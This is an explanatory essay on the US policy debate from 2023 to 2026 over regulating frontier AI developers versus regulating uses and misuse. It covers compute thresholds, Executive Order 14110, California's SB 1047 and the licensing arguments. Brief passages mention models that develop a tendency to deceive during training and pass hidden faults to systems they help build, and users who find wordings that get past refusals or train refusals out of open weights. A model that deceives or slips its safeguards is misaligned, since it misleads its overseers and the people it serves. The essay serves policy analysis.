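# Regulating frontier AI development or regulating misuse: the United States policy debate from 2023 to 2026

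## Models, uses and developers as objects of regulation

Since 2023, American lawmakers have argued over whether to place legal duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, on the people and businesses that use those models, or on both. A model here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Computers adjust these numbers while processing huge quantities of text and other data, until the model can answer questions, write software or operate other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes over time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

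The phrase "AI legislation" covers laws with different targets. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Journalists described both Colorado's 2024 AI Act and California's SB 53 of 2025 as landmark AI laws, although the Colorado act concerned bias in automated decisions and SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models.

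Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks the confusion does real damage. He argues that rules for hiring or lending software already exist and are workable, and that advocates use this to make control of frontier research look equally practical. He doubts that it is, because a training run leaves no distinctive trace for inspectors to find and no single country can hold back what others build. His objection is strong against stopping development worldwide but weaker against the state statutes, since he grants that domestic oversight can make developers within a country's reach more transparent and accountable.

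### From training run to user

To train a model, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, gathers data and runs the process for weeks or months. The few others who can intervene at this stage are chip makers, data suppliers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company already meters each customer's use for billing, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that it could cut a customer off at once, much as a bank freezes an account. They also warn that close monitoring could expose trade secrets and that officials could use the power to cut customers off against companies they dislike.

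Next, the developer tests what the model can do. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

The developer may also use a model internally before any customer has access to it, for instance to help build the next model or monitor the company's own security. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, stress this stage. If a model has developed a tendency to deceive during training, only the developer is in a position to notice, and a model with hidden faults could pass them on to the systems it helps to build.

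A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to refuse some requests and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then run the model, and anyone with some skill can alter it, including by training away its refusals. Copying the file takes seconds, as Koonin points out, and the developer cannot recall it. Open weights also appeal politically because they spread control of the technology beyond a handful of companies. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this as a trade-off between less concentrated power and weaker enforcement.

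After release, other firms adapt the model and build products on it. A deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system to work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with one or a clinic that uses one to sort patients. Deployers know the setting and can measure errors in it, but they inherit any flaws in the underlying model. Users are at the end of the chain, alongside the marketplaces, courier services and social networks through which they can act on a model's output by buying, shipping or posting something.

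### Four kinds of rule

Development rules place legal duties on those who train a model, whether or not anyone has yet used it for harm. They range from requiring developers to publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to licensing, which requires them to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Curl and Rozenshtein compare licensing of large training runs to the regimes for aerospace and nuclear energy. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government access to new models and includes an express statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

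Use rules impose duties on those who use AI for a particular activity, such as hiring or lending, and they also apply before any harm occurs. Misuse law imposes criminal or civil penalties on a person who has done harm with AI.

Entity-based regulation differs in kind from these approaches because it concerns who a law covers more than what the law requires. A company falls under the rules because of its own features, such as its research spending or revenue, regardless of the features of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

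Someone who proposes to "regulate use" may therefore mean punishing wrongdoers or requiring paperwork from ordinary businesses in advance. The federal Take It Down Act, which Sexton cites with approval, takes the first approach. It makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, but does not restrict how image generators are designed. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under serious consideration until March 2025, took the second. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect a person's access to work, credit, insurance and similar services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have owed an assessment merely for advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That is a hostile reading, and a judge might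 have rejected it, but the employer would have had to rely on the judge to do so.

Preferring use rules to development rules does not determine how heavy the burden will be. A development rule might bind five or ten American companies, while a use rule like Texas's reaches firms across the economy, most of which do not know how the model works internally.

Whether to act before or after harm is a separate question, and Curl and Rozenshtein say the answer depends on the harm. Prevention is worth more when damage is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, and with a general-purpose technology they may forbid too much. Waiting lets them learn from actual cases, but it leaves the first victims to seek compensation through slow and uncertain proceedings. Tort liability, which lets injured people sue for damages, does some of both, since it compensates victims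 afterwards and the prospect of paying encourages care beforehand.

### Measuring a training run

Any rule on AI development must define which models it covers. Most lawmakers have chosen to do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives three reasons for using compute. It tracks capability closely for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure, and the largest training runs cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

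A simple approximation gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines for the same proportionality. One of the Commission's reference models, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the Commission's figure.

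Now take a hypothetical model with 800 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That falls just short of 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act, a similar statute of the same year. Training on one trillion more tokens would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, and the laws would cover the model. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. American lawmakers who put that threshold in earlier bills were targeting models that did not yet exist. Since late 2024, critics have doubted that the threshold still identifies the dangerous models.

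### A hospital break-in under each regime

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a frontier model, uses it to find a weakness in a hospital's network, breaks in, locks the patient records and demands money.

Federal law already prohibits cyberattacks carried out with AI models, mainly through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The Act forbids unauthorised access to obtain information, intentional damage to a computer by means of a program or command, and extortion through threats or demands connected with such damage. These are offences whether the attacker writes the code by hand or has a model write it. Damage that impairs patients' medical care carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence. If the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, the maximum rises to twenty years, or to life if someone dies. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies,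 so police can act before any damage is done.

Other statutes supplement it. The wire fraud statute, section 1343, covers electronic fraud even when nobody broke into a computer, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), and section 1028 covers identity fraud. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing all three statutes against people who use AI for illegal intrusions.

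Under this regime, the legal duty falls mainly on the criminal. The hospital may sue the attacker within two years, but it can recover damages only if it finds the attacker and the attacker has money. It cannot use the same statute against the developer for a careless product, because section 1030 bars suits for negligent design of software. It could bring an ordinary tort claim, but Curl and Rozenshtein say courts would then have to decide what reasonable care means for a general-purpose tool and how much of the damage to attribute to a company whose customer broke the law. A great deal of hacking also continues despite the ban. The FBI received 800,944 complaints of cybercrime in 2022, decades after Congress passed the act, with potential losses above $10.3 billion, though these figures don't measure how much crime the act has prevented.

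Use rules barely apply to this case. If the hospital used AI to sort patients, a law of the Texas type could require it to assess that system for unfair treatment first, but the criminal would not comply with such a requirement. A legislature could write a narrower use rule, such as one requiring sellers of AI tools for security testing to check who their customers are, which might have stopped this buyer.

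Development rules place duties on the company that trained the model, and these apply months before the break-in. A strict version would require the company to test the model for hacking ability, withhold it or limit access if the results were bad, and guard the weights against theft. The state statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model. One criminal's attack on one hospital may not qualify as such an incident. California can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. ARI is an advocacy group that wants such a law. A developer could follow its published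 framework fully and still have sold the criminal access to a model that could help with the attack. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have added a duty of reasonable care.

Entity-based regulation changes the result if the criminal used one of the company's smaller models. A model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations may still write good attack code, and a rule based only on each model's training compute would not cover it. Under the $1 billion test, the company is covered, and the legislature can choose to regulate everything it does, including its small models, its internal projects and its vetting of employees who could leak the weights. But a laboratory that spent $200 million and produced a model just as good at hacking would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exemption of smaller companies as a merit because it spares startups and concentrates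 scarce regulators on the largest developers, but it is a merit only as long as dangerous capabilities remain expensive to develop.

If a model is open-weight, almost every duty that depends on monitoring customers no longer applies, because the developer never sees a criminal's requests and has no account to close. The developer must therefore meet any legal requirements before publishing the model. The criminal remains just as liable for misusing it.

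The government can also help the hospital defend itself, an approach that falls under none of these regimes. Executive Order 14409 partly takes this approach. It directs officials to give operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, access to security tools and, where appropriate, to frontier models.

### Federal and state law

Congress and the fifty state legislatures can each write all these kinds of rules. Sexton reported that in May 2026 California and New York regulated frontier development but the federal government did not. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* later reported that three states had frontier safety framework statutes.

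Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a statute states that it overrides state law, from preemption that courts infer. Courts find field preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, as in nuclear safety. They find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court has inconsistently applied a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety.

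The effect of federal preemption on state AI laws would depend largely on the wording of the statute. If Congress barred states from regulating the development of frontier models, the RAISE Act would probably be preempted, while state laws against hacking would probably survive. It is less clear whether state negligence suits against developers would survive, and the answer might depend on a savings clause, which lists the state laws Congress means to preserve. Supporters of broad preemption generally want one national rule and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state experiments, and they point out that state courts often compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect.

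Executive orders do not directly preempt state AI laws, as the law firm Benesch concluded in its review of the Trump administration's efforts to replace those laws with a national standard. The White House needs a statute from Congress, or a regulation authorized by one, to preempt them.

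## 2023 to early 2024: licensing proposals and the case for regulating uses instead

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Over the following year, supporters and critics of licensing published most of the arguments that lawmakers have repeated since.

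### The May 2023 hearing

Altman's written proposal was less strict than its reputation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, along with testing before release. Under registration, officials only learn that a model exists, whereas under licensing they can refuse it. At the hearing he chose the stricter option and proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own, GeekWire (2023) reported.

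Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, was more wary of the companies and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial. He also wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI. Altman was less enthusiastic about regulation when he next testified, in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down.

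IBM called its alternative "precision regulation". It argued that Congress should set the strictest rules for dangerous uses of AI, such as credit decisions and police investigations, and should not regulate the technology itself. In testimony reproduced in full in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which people use to build both desks and aeroplanes. The law has different rules for the two products but does not regulate the wrench. IBM reasoned that a tool's danger depends on its use and that Congress can list the dangerous uses in advance. Companies with high-risk uses would have to assess their systems for bias and other effects on the public.

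IBM did want developers to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. It disagreed with Altman over whether the government should be able to stop a model because of what unknown users might do with it. IBM's position depends on its second premise, that Congress can list the dangerous uses in advance, and supporters of development rules attacked that premise first.

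### The case for acting during development

The most detailed argument for rules on development was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper made three claims about frontier models.

First, developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Other researchers disputed this interpretation. Users also keep finding abilities after release; asking a model to reason step by step, for example, improved its answers. Second, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, because people find wordings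 that get past its refusals. Third, models spread quickly, through open release, theft or imitation.

If these claims are right, a law that covers only banks, hospitals and power companies will miss users whom legislators did not foresee, as well as criminals and hostile governments, which are much harder to regulate than domestic businesses. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover development, release and later modification.

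The paper said that the models on the market in 2023 did not yet appear capable of severely endangering public safety, but that regulators should assume the next generation might be, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. A footnote suggested 10^26 operations as the size of a training run perhaps larger than any so far. Whether models trained with more computation than that would have such abilities, and whether the abilities would arrive without warning, were empirical questions.

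Under the proposed regime, experts, developers and consumer representatives would write safety standards covering risk assessments, outside scrutiny and the conditions for release. Companies would report to the government on the models they were building, and the law would protect whistleblowers. A regulator would enforce the standards with fines, public announcements of violations and, in egregious cases, exclusion from the market.

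Licensing was the most tentative part of the paper's proposal. A government could require a licence for wide release, as it does for new drugs, or earlier, for training. The paper's precedents for licensing training were the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights and the federal registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In both cases the research is hazardous before anyone sells a product.

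Critics often overlooked the paper's many reservations. It said that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. It warned that early rules might become fixed while the technology changed and might slow safety research, and that regulators who lacked expertise might come to depend on the companies they supervised. It suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

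Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) later tried to deal with the hardening problem in *From Principles to Rules* by recommending that regulators begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write detailed rules as they learn. This approach assumes that officials who know too little to write good rules can still recognise bad practice. That is plausible, but governments would need to hire expert staff quickly.

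### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for legislation. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This combined Altman's approach with part of IBM's. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

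Besides licensing, the outline proposed letting people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. Companies that used AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them a human review.

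The senators' framework gave GPT-4 as its example of a general-purpose model, so licensing would have started with a product already on sale, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, wanted evidence of large-scale danger before requiring a license for any model.

Blumenthal defended the plan on September 12 against colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he replied that the country has laws on drug and airline safety, but nobody concludes that it can do without rules for medical devices or cars. The comparison supports new rules but doesn't show which kind. A car maker must meet safety standards before it sells a car, much as a licensed AI developer would have to before releasing a model. But car standards cover one product with a known purpose,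 which is closer to what IBM wanted.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licences for both advanced models and high-risk uses. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Congress did not pass any.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main requirement for frontier developers was to give the government information. A company had to notify the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model of that type might help someone design a pathogen. The order did not require licences or prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model.

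The company had to report its training activities, who possessed the model weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards. The Commerce Department could revise the thresholds.

Organisations with very large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The two thresholds fit together:

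10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the same run would take about a month, so the order covered clusters that could produce a reportable model within weeks. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

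Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the developers' reports. This 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. Critics objected that he had stretched a law about defence supplies to cover commercial software, and in March 2024 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". The objection had some merit, but the order used the act only to collect information, which was far easier to defend than forbidding the release of a model would have been.

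Schuett and colleagues noted that the order's reporting duties applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. They also thought that the United States, Britain and the European Union had already decided to regulate frontier AI and only had to choose how. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether training a model can do harm

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* and then became one of its first public critics. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI models rather than their development. He reasoned that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act, so developing one cannot be harmful. The law does not punish the makers of computers or paper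 when a customer writes a blackmail note, and Howard thought it should treat the makers of models the same way.

The case for regulating uses instead of development depends on what counts as use. Anderljung and colleagues argued that requiring a licence only for release might come too late, because developers use models internally first and models can be stolen before release. Howard could answer that a rule on internal use is still a rule on use. But that rule would apply to the same company, at almost the same time, as a rule on development.

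Howard wanted regulation to supplement the courts, and he supported the European Union's proposed rules for high-risk applications. He also wanted people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and, in some cases, to undergo audits first. He wrote that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the two sides disagreed about whether this kind of defence would be enough.

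Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the education company Coursera, likewise called for regulating applications instead of the technology. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Inspecting the motor alone doesn't reveal which, so he argued that the law should deal with the finished product. This approach works well for a model that other firms build into their own products, but less well when the developer sells the model directly to the public as a chatbot. The developer is then also supplying the application, so even a rule that covers only uses would apply to it.

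### Whether a model can recognise misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that the harm in a model's output depends on who is asking, for what purpose and what happens next. Because an attacker can hide that context, they argued, the model lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and no amount of training can make it reliably refuse misuse. They concluded that people cannot leave the prevention of misuse to the model, and that policymakers searching for a dangerous level of training compute had no meaningful basis for choosing one.

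Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted much of the premise. They pointed out that the same copywriting skill can be used for a company's internal communications or for propaganda, and that developers cannot tell these uses apart during training. They therefore argued for safeguards at every stage, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that safeguards should be sought outside the model.

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed with some of their points but rejected their claim as a general rule. He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that ruling out either kind entirely does not help.

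O'Keefe's position seems right, because requests differ in how much they reveal about the sender's intentions. A request for a persuasive email reveals almost nothing, but a request for complete instructions to make a nerve agent reveals enough to justify refusal, and a developer loses little by refusing it to everyone. A patient attacker may still split the dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Experiments are needed to measure how often this works, and the rate may differ between fraud, hacking and weapons. Refusals protect much less in open-weight models, since users can remove them.

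### The test of marginal risk

Critics of development rules also questioned how their opponents measured danger. A model may give correct information about explosives that people could also find in a library. In early 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers applied a test of marginal risk to open-weight models. The test compares what wrongdoers can do with a model to what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software, and it accounts for existing defences such as spam filters. Critics argued that regulation can prevent only the harm a model adds, so those who want to restrict models should first show that the added harm is large.

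Suppose 10 criminal groups a year succeed in a certain kind of attack without AI, and 12 succeed once a new model is available. The model's marginal risk is two additional attacks a year, even if all 12 groups used it.

Some of the early evidence is weak by this test. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The result is alarming, but it does not show how much the system would help a terrorist build a working weapon, since the terrorist would still have to make the substance and spread it. The system was also narrow, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave systems of that kind to other laws.

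The marginal risk test can miss risk that builds up over successive models. If each new model adds two successful attacks and regulators compare it only with the models already available, every model may pass while the total keeps rising. Regulators can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2022. A harder problem is that someone has to test a model before release to learn what it adds, and an outsider can do that only if the developer cooperates or the law compels it. Taking the marginal risk test seriously therefore supports some development rules, at least for testing and reporting. There was little evidence about marginal risk in early 2024, but hacking tests supplied much more in 2026.

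### Concentration of power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it. Howard made this his main objection to licensing. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to deny the public the full model and offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Company insiders would keep full access, and others would try to get it through bribery, blackmail or theft. If AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared, the few people with access could become more powerful than any state. He thought a licensing board would make things worse, because it would decide who may build the technology and the largest companies would try to capture the board.

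Howard's argument treats prevention as all or nothing. Drug approval does not make drugs impossible to abuse, and Anderljung and colleagues hoped only to reduce misuse. The gap between insiders and the public also did not depend on regulation. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI already withheld its model weights, partly to protect its intellectual property. Some development rules would restrain insiders, for example by protecting whistleblowers and requiring outside scrutiny.

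Howard's concern about competition is harder to dismiss. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. The size of this effect depends partly on how much a licence costs compared with training a model. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training at tens of millions of dollars, and Howard puts it at about $100 million. A $1 million licence would hardly deter anyone who could afford that, but a licence that took two years to get, or that barred the publication of weights, could close the market to newcomers.

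### Enforcement and attackers abroad

Howard also thought that limits on training compute would be impossible to enforce. Any large company or government could pay for a frontier training run at 2023 prices. Volunteers might even pool their own computers instead of using a data centre, because the chips that run computer games can also train models. Howard cited SETI@Home, in which people lent their home computers to the search for extraterrestrial life. He argued that governments would have to monitor everyone's computer to stop such a group.

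He admitted that a volunteer effort on this scale would be difficult to organise. It would also be technically difficult, because chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Experiments could test whether volunteers could overcome this. Even if a few could, a law that covered only the largest commercial training runs would still cover the models that most people use.

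The senators heard conflicting testimony about how much control the United States has over AI development. Altman told them in May that few chips are competitive for training and that the United States has power over the companies involved, which would help it set international standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, told them in September that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development and that foreign buyers have alternatives. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in that claim, since controls on chips would reduce its sales. Dally also called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction.

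Durbin raised the same difficulty from the government's side, noting that an American agency would have no authority over what other countries build. This seriously limits development rules, but it also limits use rules and misuse law, because a hacker abroad can ignore both. A development rule at least binds an American company whose model the hacker rents. It loses that advantage if the hacker can get an equally good foreign model, so the advantage depends on how far foreign developers lag behind American ones. Researchers can measure that gap, and it changes from year to year.

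### Weights that nobody can recall

Supporters of development rules emphasize how quickly models spread, and Anderljung and colleagues give several examples. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the imitation fell short of the original. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many tests.

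The paper therefore argued that the law should apply before a model is released. It called open models a public good, but said developers should withhold potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that release was safe. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it.

The same examples can support the opposite conclusion. If competitors reproduce most advances within one or two years, as the paper says they commonly do, withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities, which is useful if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses. Howard expected defenders to do better with open models, because many more experts could study the threats and respond to them. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help computer security more than it helps attackers, provided defenders find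 and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Both sides thus relied partly on predictions about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and in 2023 neither had much data on frontier models to support them.

### Damage beyond anyone's ability to pay

Howard wanted the law to work mainly through liability, with legal consequences for people who do something bad. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. A hypothetical developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss would be at most $10 million a year.

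Expected harm per year: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected payment per year: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and removed the risk would save society ten times that much. The developer would still lose money on it, even if the law made the developer fully liable, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. The threat of prison also doesn't deter every attacker. Where a disaster of this size is plausible, there is therefore a good case for making developers take precautions in advance. But it was unproven that frontier models made such a disaster plausible, and people who put the chance at one in a billion had no reason to accept the conclusion.

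Howard also answered that licensing might itself cause an irreparable disaster. He warned that if it concentrated control of the most powerful technology in a few hands, legislators might never be able to undo the effects. At least one rule on frontier development proved easy to undo, since Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. But the order only required reports, so it did not test Howard's prediction about licensing.

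## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

Congress enacted none of the licensing plans of 2023. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would impose safety duties on frontier developers without requiring them to seek permission. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill gave people who had argued about development rules in general terms a specific text to debate, but several of the most repeated claims about it were wrong or only half right.

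### What the final bill required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would update the two compute thresholds every year. It could not lower the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

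A model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $139 million and the bill covers the model, but at $1.40 it costs about $97 million and the model is exempt. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, complained in a joint letter with seven other groups that nobody can find an average price because cloud customers negotiate individual discounts. This could have mattered for a model near the cost threshold, but the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate.

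Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including any that other people might add by altering the model, and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and security details removed.

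Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use, even internally.

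Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. To decide whether a company had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The bill prescribed no particular tests, so the standard would have risen as the industry's methods improved, but it would have stayed low if the whole industry was careless.

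The bill defined critical harm narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

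The attack on a single hospital described earlier would probably fall short of this, though a series of such attacks might qualify.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This was a version of the marginal risk test. Other covered models did not qualify as "elsewhere," so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to an equally dangerous large rival, though it could still point to a smaller model outside the bill. The test therefore partly dealt with the problem of risk that builds up over successive models.

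The bill would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish the audit report with redactions. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

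The whistleblower rules went further than existing California law, which mainly protected employees who reported illegal conduct. SB 1047 would have protected anyone who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes a possible example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

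The attorney general could sue for civil penalties if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million if the compute cost $150 million. Courts could also award damages, which the bill did not cap, and issue orders against a developer before any harm occurred.

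### What the amendments changed

Much of the early opposition concerned provisions that the legislature later removed. In May 2024 a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* explained that a company cannot certify that a model lacks dangerous abilities before it has a model to test. The objection was sound, and it followed from what supporters of development rules had written in 2023 about unpredictable abilities. The final bill instead required a plan before training and an assessment before use.

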